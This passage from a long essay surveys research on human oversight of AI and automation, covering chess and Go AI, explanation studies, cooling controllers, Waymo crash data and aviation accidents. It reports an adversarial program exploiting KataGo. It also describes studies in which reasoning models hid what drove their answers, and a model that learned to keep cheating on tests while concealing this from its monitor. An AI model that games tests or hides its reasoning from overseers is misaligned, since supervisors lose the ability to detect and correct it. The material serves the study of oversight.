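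Research on Go shows how a person might still help a much stronger machine. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. A human player would probably have noticed the danger to the ring, but people found this weakness only after another program had searched for it.

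### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

A machine can also help people before they have to decide. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes teams that combine human and machine abilities at each move from arrangements in which a person learns from the machine and later decides alone. The second arrangement directly tests whether people can understand the machine, because it requires them to absorb some of its knowledge.

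*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people can learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues looked in these activations for concepts, which they defined as units of knowledge that help with some task and that another player can learn.

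They compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with a worse one that it had considered. Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ₜ those after *t* moves of the worse one. A concept is a list of weights *v*, and the weighted sum *v* · *z* measures how strongly a position shows it. The researchers looked for the *v* that minimises

‖*v*‖₁, such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*,

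where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Keeping this sum small favours concepts that involve few of the network's units. For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This procedure produced many candidate concepts, but the researchers kept fewer than 2% of them. To find out which were teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested whether it chose the full program's move in new positions. They also required the weaker version to have agreed with the full program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions before training, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from grandmasters' games could describe those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

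Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
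| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four players solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. All four were taught, so the study had no control group to show how much they would have improved just by solving more puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

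A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how well the grandmasters could predict the machine. Their comments give some evidence that they also understood it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the opposing king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen later and still gain an advantage. The players could follow such plans once they saw them, though one called an idea "not natural". The study didn't test whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong.

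Other evidence suggests that strong play may rely on features that don't closely match human concepts. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. People might still be able to learn what the deeper layers represent, since Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero and the grandmasters apparently learned some of them.

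### Predicting a machine without catching its mistakes

Pilots have sometimes been surprised by what their aircraft's automation did, and being able to predict a machine's behavior might help anyone who supervises one. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this using apartment prices. Participants had help from a simple pricing model, and some could see exactly how it weighted each feature of an apartment.

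People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at predicting the apartment prices it would give. But seeing the weights made people worse at noticing large mistakes, such as when the model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The extra numbers may have distracted them from how odd the apartment was.

The participants might also have done better to leave the decision to the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that people working alone in this research were off by an average of $331,000, people with the model's help by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. It reports the same pattern in other studies that had seemed to show the value of explanations. Explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but the model alone was still more accurate.

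### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

Bansal and colleagues designed experiments in which people and the machine were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers earned bonuses for high accuracy, and on the reviews they couldn't earn one just by copying the machine.

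Some workers saw only the machine's recommendation and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words that supported the recommendation. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Seeing the recommendation and confidence score raised this to 89%, which was better than either people or the machine alone. Workers who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve results on the other two tasks either, even when an expert wrote them.

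On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations that supported only the machine's answer made people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. A plausible reason made wrong advice easier to accept, much as false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones in the political conversations described earlier. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about five percentage points when the machine was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from such obvious errors to rely on the machine less.

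In each set of 50 reviews, the machine made seven mistakes among the 25 answers with the lowest confidence scores and only one among the other 25, so someone short of time could have used the score to concentrate on the first group. The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers when the score was low. This made people less likely to follow the machine in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

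Explanations can help if they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Tracing a marked route takes much less work than finding one. A highlighted phrase in a review doesn't save the same work, because the reader still has to judge the whole review. Similarly, a surgeon would gain more from seeing the bed record that led to a cancellation than from reading a paragraph on why cancellations are sometimes necessary.

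### When a human partner makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the 370 results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

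| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

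On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the results come from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 results come from creation tasks, such as writing a text. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

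Whether the person or the machine was better alone mattered even more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same arrangement both to detect fake hotel reviews and to identify birds in photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems in the analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who couldn't recognise a fake review had little basis for deciding when the AI had missed one. Something similar may have happened in chess as the programs overtook their human partners.

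If a program makes better decisions than people do, a hospital may not make it safer by having someone approve each decision, because that person may reverse more good decisions than bad ones. But the experiments mostly measured average performance on short tasks, so they don't show whether a person might prevent a rare disaster while making everyday decisions somewhat less accurate. They also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and the results varied widely. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, which is consistent with what Bansal and colleagues found about explanations.

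People and machines can also divide a task rather than have a person approve every decision. Only three of the experiments assigned each partner separate parts in advance, as the theory of algorithmic delegates recommends. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the task works better.

### Deferring without understanding

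If overruling a better machine usually makes things worse, people might do best to follow it even when they don't understand it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the strongest form of this view AI preemptionism. It holds that someone who recognises an AI system as reliably better than she is should replace her own reasons with its answer, because adding her own opinion would only reduce her accuracy. On the hotel reviews, for example, people who saw the AI's answer and also used their own judgement were right 69% of the time, but they would have been right 73% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

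Lange rejects preemptionism because an AI system may lack information that its user has, and because its good record can make it seem infallible. Users who stop thinking about a problem may also lose the ability to notice errors. He proposes that they defer by default but withhold or reconsider their trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
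- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

A ward manager who knows that the lift is broken would have a reason of the fourth kind to question a transfer to the fourth floor. She wouldn't need to understand how the program ranks patients, but it would help her to know whether the program receives reports about lifts. Lange's rule therefore requires less than Liu and Xu do, but it is still demanding because someone has to establish where the program is reliable and keep looking for errors.

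### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to give supervisors the explanation they lack with AlphaZero. How much this helps depends on the text's monitorability, meaning how well a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing. Sensible reasoning may still omit what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning omits things that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and an honest account of its reasoning would have included the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and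 DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both and may have higher or lower rates, but researchers can repeat the test on any model whose reasoning they can read.

A model's written reasoning can help reveal cheating even when it is incomplete. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, where it sometimes learned to cheat on the tests instead of solving the problem (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). A second model detected 95% of the main kinds of cheating when it read the first model's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers also penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

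A supervisor should therefore take it seriously if a program writes that it plans to mislead her, but should not be as reassured if it writes nothing suspicious. At a disclosure rate of 25%, the program's reasoning would not mention the hint in three out of four answers that relied on one. A hospital that trained its program to write explanations its managers liked could make this worse, because the program might learn to leave out whatever they objected to.

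### Checking instead of understanding

Mathematics offers clear examples of results that people can check without following how anyone reached them. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that worked through more than a thousand cases, too many for a person to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that could be verified by a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

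The same method works for a proof written by an AI system. Readers have to trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does, but they don't need to understand the proof. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that people must always understand how a machine reached its result. Tests can check AI-written code in a similar way, but less completely, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

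Few of the hospital's decisions come with a proof, but its staff can check parts of many of them.

| Decision or result | What a check can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the statement is the one people meant |
| A list of bed assignments | No bed has two patients, and every ward has the right equipment | Whether the patients who most need a bed get one |
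| A forecast of tomorrow's arrivals | How accurate it was, within a day | How it will do in a rare emergency |
| Sending a patient home | Whether he returns within a month | Whether anyone could have prevented the harm |
| Cancelling an operation | What happened to the patient afterwards | What would have happened if the operation had gone ahead |
| Choosing between two patients for one bed | Whether the program followed the hospital's rule | Whether the rule is fair |

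Checking can replace understanding when people agree in advance on what counts as a good result, can test for it with reasonable effort, and can act on what they find before a mistake does serious harm. Proofs, scheduling constraints and repeated short-term forecasts largely meet these conditions. For forecasts, a long track record can replace an explanation if circumstances stay similar.

Checking outcomes isn't enough when they are late, disputed or irreversible. A hospital may find out only after months that a program has been sending elderly patients home too soon, when the harm can't be undone. When staff disagree about which of two patients deserves a bed, no later measurement will settle the question. In such cases someone has to examine the program's reasons before it acts, including what information it used and which goals it put first. This doesn't require understanding everything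 that happens inside the program. For example, a surgeon whose patient's hip replacement was cancelled because of an outdated bed record could correct the record without studying the program's code.

A hospital can also change a decision to make it easier to check. If the program had to propose cancellations an hour before they took effect, the surgeon could confirm that the recovery bed was empty while her patient still had his place on the list. But this would help only if the program proposed few enough cancellations for her to check each one.

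## Automated controllers in service in cooling plants and on roads

Some automated controllers act too often for people to approve each decision. Google put one in charge of cooling in several of its data centres in 2018, and Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Records from these services show how controllers perform under real load, which short experiments with volunteers can't.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

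Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that a data centre's computers produce. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a program that advised Google's staff on how to run this equipment. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. Some predicted how much energy the whole building would use for each unit of energy its computers used. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the program could avoid settings that would break an operating limit. Staff reviewed the advice and carried it out themselves.

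To measure the savings, the researchers switched the advice on and off at a working data centre. Cooling used 40% less energy with the advice on. Total overhead, which includes cooling and all other energy not used for computing, fell by 15%. A centre that used 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing would have saved 1.8 units.

The operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work. So the operators wanted to give up control, which fits Aghion and Tirole's account of a principal with too many decisions to study. By August 2018, the algorithm was managing the cooling at several centres by itself, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

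Gamble and Gao (2018) describe the newer system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it reads the sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and picks the combination that would use the least energy within the operators' limits. It rejects any action whose predicted effects are too uncertain. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen settings against a second set of limits before applying them. If the controller breaks a limit or an operator switches it off, the older rule-based system takes over gradually, to avoid a sudden disruption to the plant.

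At launch, the data centres used 12% less energy per unit of cooling under the controller than they had in the past, and nine months later they used about 30% less. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the growing amount of training data. That is plausible, but a comparison with the past can't separate the controller's effect from that of other changes over the same months. The 30% is lower than the 40% from 2016, but the two numbers measure different things, and Google had kept the automatic controller within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

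### Trials in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later measured the savings more carefully in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building control systems, to test a similar controller on a university campus and at a site that combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

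The new controller and Trane's existing one ran each site on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change, when the previous controller's choices still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The new controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the equipment was running near its maximum and the controller had few choices to make.

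Every five minutes the controller considers up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Ten neural networks predict what each combination would do to energy use and to every measurement that has a limit. If *m* is the average of the ten predictions for some measurement, *s* is their standard deviation, and *u* is the upper limit, the controller keeps a combination only if

*m* + *s* ≤ *u*.

Suppose the water must not exceed 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. The controller keeps the combination if the standard deviation is 0.5 °F but rejects it if it is 1 °F. Among the remaining combinations, it usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for uncertainty. In about one decision in 20, it instead favours a promising combination whose effects are uncertain, to learn from the result.

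This experimenting was necessary because the old controller had followed fixed rules and left many settings unchanged for the whole period, so its records didn't show what other settings would do. Networks trained on those records often made predictions that depended only on the state of the plant, not on the settings. Luo and colleagues ended up training the new controller only on data from the days it ran the plant, although they had about ten times as much data from the old one.

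Experiments are fairly easy to run in a cooling system. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, report that another Google controller could safely regulate temperature and airflow on a server floor within a few hours. A hospital may have years of records from its bed meetings with the same gap, but it couldn't fill that gap by sending patients to unusual wards to see what happened.

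The trials in these buildings compared a learning controller with Trane's controller, which already ran the equipment. People wrote the rules for Trane's controller, set its limits and watched over it. The trials are therefore good evidence that a learning controller can outdo fixed rules, but weak evidence that it could replace people who make decisions together. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that they were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

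### Turning managers' knowledge into limits

Before the trials, Luo and colleagues asked Trane and the building managers what the controller must never do. They arrived at 59 limits on its actions, such as the lowest permitted water temperature setting, and 24 on the results, such as how warm the water supply could become. The managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance, let alone as mathematical inequalities. It was also very hard to get them to put a number on how bad a small breach would be.

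Some of the limits conflicted and at times ruled out every possible action. Others were too strict. The engineers noticed that the old controller was doing sensible things that the new one was not allowed to do, so they worked through these cases with Trane and relaxed the limits.

Both methods of checking can reveal limits that are too strict. A limit that everyone forgot is harder to find, because the controller runs normally until it does something harmful. The main safeguard against this in the trials was that it was easy to take control back. If the new controller breached a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old controller took over. Either company could also switch the new controller off, and a person at Trane had to switch it on again.

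Even a correct limit can be hard for a supervisor to apply. In one case, the water had to stay at or below 45 °F, but the controller set a chiller to 47 °F. The chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the one that measured the shared supply, so a setting of 47 °F produced water at 45 °F. The controller had learned to correct for the faulty reading. An operator who checked only the setting, and not the temperature of the supply, might have overruled a good decision.

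### What a driverless taxi decides

Waymo's cars operate at Level 4 on a scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At this level the car does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as in a particular area or suitable weather. The passenger chooses the destination, and the company decides where and when the service runs. The car sets its speed, selects its lane and determines when to give way.

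Remote staff play a limited role. Waymo says a car in an unusual situation can contact a person for information that helps it interpret its surroundings. It also says an outside audit found the programme consistent with good industry practice. A person who answers occasional questions can help a car stopped at confusing roadworks, but is unlikely to prevent a collision that develops within a second.

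Public records don't show clearly how much remote staff do. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that federal crash reports use a single code for remote operators, whether they steer a car from a distance or only advise it. Companies have also used the code differently. Cruise, a Waymo competitor that has since closed, applied it to its driverless cars, while Waymo reported that its cars had no operator.

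### How often the cars crash

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault.

Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, the period they studied, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. Companies had to report even tiny collisions at the time, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often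 than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury (Waymo's data) | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo's data) | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's data) | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
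| Serious enough to report to police (IIHS) | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60 to 76% |

The counts in Waymo's rows, and the 203 in the last row, follow from the published rates and mileage. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for these counts. They allow only for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the human rate, which may matter more.

Drivers don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without that correction, the first reduction in the table would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human rates for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't corrected this way, so any underreporting would make human drivers look safer than they are.

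Many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with a passenger on board, so empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in severity. But they can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes are down by as much as its injury crashes.

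The advantage also varies by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though that figure is based on few crashes.

### Which people the cars are better than

The human crash rate covers everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or half asleep. To take over competently, a controller has to match the people it replaces, so the fairer comparison for an automated taxi is with professional drivers. Waymo acknowledges that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers allow this comparison. A typical professional may well crash less often than the average driver, but the difference is probably too small to offset an 82% reduction.

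The comparisons exclude freeways and don't adjust for time of day, although people crash more late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars haven't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

The company can also withdraw its cars when conditions are bad. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) mentions that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its cars could not handle floods. The suspension was probably sensible, but it removed the risk of its taxis crashing in those conditions, while the human figures include everyone who tried to drive through the water.

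### Failures that crash rates miss

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that they formed a queue. The company said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help.

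If 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 40 requests a minute. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when requests arrive at random, but if 100 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. In Ashby's terms, the system had enough variety to help one car but not a whole fleet. Human drivers were also slow at the dark junctions, but they didn't all depend on the same few people. A car that waits in a junction for an answer can delay an ambulance, but it doesn't add to the crash rate unless somebody hits it.

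In 2025, Waymo's cars also drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, although American drivers generally have to stop while children are getting on or off. Federal regulators opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled its software. Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo had updated the cars. A software update can correct every car overnight, which is impossible with human drivers, but any fault that the update doesn't fix remains in every car.

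Crash records leave out near misses with children. Teoh and colleagues mention a collision in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating it. Cruise's worst failure also happened in an unusual situation, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the person along the road.

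### Whether other drivers can predict the cars

Other road users also take part in the process, and they have a second or two to work out what a driverless car will do. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymo's cars often braked for no apparent reason, drivers behind would hit them more often than they hit other cars. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did.

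In Waymo's own data, its cars also appear to improve least on human drivers in rear-end crashes. These account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes and are 48% less frequent than with human drivers, while crashes between vehicles at junctions are 96% less frequent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found the same reduction at junctions over the first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%. A careful car has less control over being hit by other vehicles than over hitting them.

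Jang's results are harder to interpret. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the driverless car was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. The driverless cars may have stopped because they detected the danger and could do nothing more, or they may have stopped where nobody expected it. The crash reports, which the companies write, don't show which. Jang also used a language model to classify the reports, and it identified the type of crash correctly about 74% of the time, although the figures for stationary cars come partly from separate fields in the reports.

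Crash records are even less informative about how people change their behaviour. Once pedestrians learn that a Waymo car will stop for them, some may step out in front of it more readily, and drivers may cut in. This could slow journeys without causing any crashes. It could also cause crashes with other cars if people behave the same way around human drivers. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same streets before and after the cars arrive.

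### Comparing the two transfers

Neither controller needed much information about how people think. Sensors measure most of what matters in a cooling plant, and the hard part was turning the managers' standards into limits. A car has to anticipate what other people intend to do, but their position and speed are good proxies for the next few seconds. However, a controller can still break an explicit rule, as the cars did when they failed to stop for school buses as the law requires.

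The controllers also had little means of persuading their supervisors. The cooling controller was rewarded for saving energy but could not send the managers messages. When a limit was too strict, engineers had to notice and agree a change with Trane. If a controller could argue for looser limits, its reward would encourage it to do so, because looser limits allow larger savings. A taxi influences people mainly by how it moves, such as by edging forward at a junction until someone lets it in.

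People need to understand a driverless taxi's controller faster than a cooling plant's. Google's operators were surprised when the controller produced colder water than usual in winter, but they could check the result on a meter and switch the controller off if they were worried. People near a taxi have no time to check, so they have to be able to predict what it will do. If the controller fails, a cooling plant can return to its old rules within minutes. A taxi has no driver to take over, so it can only stop, and a stopped car may be a hazard.

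Both services had good sensors, measurable results and little opportunity for persuasion, so their success can't show which of these was necessary. Luo and colleagues couldn't even tell which of their own technical adjustments had helped, because three months was too short to run different versions side by side. Any average over the surviving services is also skewed in their favour, because it leaves out the ones that failed. Uber and Cruise each ended their driverless programmes after a single notorious crash.

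Alternating conditions by day could isolate some of the causes. A building could run the same controller every day but show its operators an explanation only every other day, then compare how often they were right to overrule it with and without one. Researchers can't use this method to test conditions that a service avoids. Waymo's 271 million miles on city streets are strong evidence of how its cars will drive the next million miles on the same streets, but little evidence of how they would drive in a blizzard.

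## Field studies of people left to supervise automation

Many automated systems do most of the work but leave a person, such as a pilot, plant operator or doctor, responsible for noticing the machine's mistakes and doing whatever it can't do. Engineers and psychologists have studied people in this role since long before machine learning, mainly in industrial plants and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

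*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why this arrangement goes wrong. It starts with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and wants to eliminate them. He automates everything he can and leaves the rest to the operator, often with little thought about whether the remaining tasks make a sensible job. In the invented hospital, the program might assign all the ordinary beds and leave the operations manager with power cuts, outbreaks and patients who fit no category.

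The operator also has to take over when the machine fails, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a machine, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. She also needs more skill than she would in normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong when she steps in.

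An operator's knowledge of the process fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Even an expert needs time to find out what the process is doing. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, but someone responding to an alarm can't prepare that way.

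Between failures, the operator's job is to watch, but experiments show that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

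Checking the machine's decisions is harder still. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator can't verify each decision as it happens. She can only judge whether it looks acceptable, and if her judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough for this either. This part of the argument is strongest where there is no simple check, such as a manager confirming that no bed has been assigned to two patients.

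Bainbridge drew on laboratory experiments and observations from industry but did not measure how often supervision fails, so her account is more useful for predicting what kind of trouble to expect than how often to expect it. It also implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Air France flight 447

An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), using recorders recovered from the seabed two years after the accident. Shortly after two in the morning, the captain left two copilots in the cockpit while the autopilot flew the plane at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot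 disconnected.

| Time after disconnection | What happened | What the instruments indicated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft rolled right, and the pilot flying raised the nose | The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the stall warning sounded briefly twice |
| 11 seconds | The other pilot said they had lost the speeds | Messages reported the loss of automatic functions |
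| 31 seconds | The aircraft was climbing, and the other pilot asked several times for a descent | The left display was correct again, but the standby instrument was not |
| 46 seconds | The pilot flying increased thrust and kept raising the nose | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned | All the recorded speeds became invalid, and the stall warning stopped |
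| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The pilot flying lowered the nose | The speeds became valid, and the stall warning started again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea | |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The usual remedy is to lower the nose. BEA concluded that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it and never recognised the stall. The stall warning could have misled them because it stopped when the stall was severe and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

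All three pilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–09 training season. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience, including 368 in the previous six months, but in those six months he had made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Since the autopilot normally flies the plane between take-off and landing, he had probably done little flying by hand, and even less at high altitude.

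The comprehensibility condition failed. The pilots knew within seconds that their speed readings were wrong, but in the four minutes they had, they couldn't work out what the aircraft was doing. The autopilot didn't need the pilots' understanding of the task and couldn't manipulate them. It had lost the information it needed to fly, so it handed over control when the aircraft was hardest to understand.

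### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic system called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS took its data from a single faulty sensor, and Boeing had not disclosed the system, according to the summary of *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

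Investigators found that the sensor, a replacement, hadn't been calibrated properly, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The aircraft had similar problems on the flight before the crash, but the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and nobody fixed the fault.

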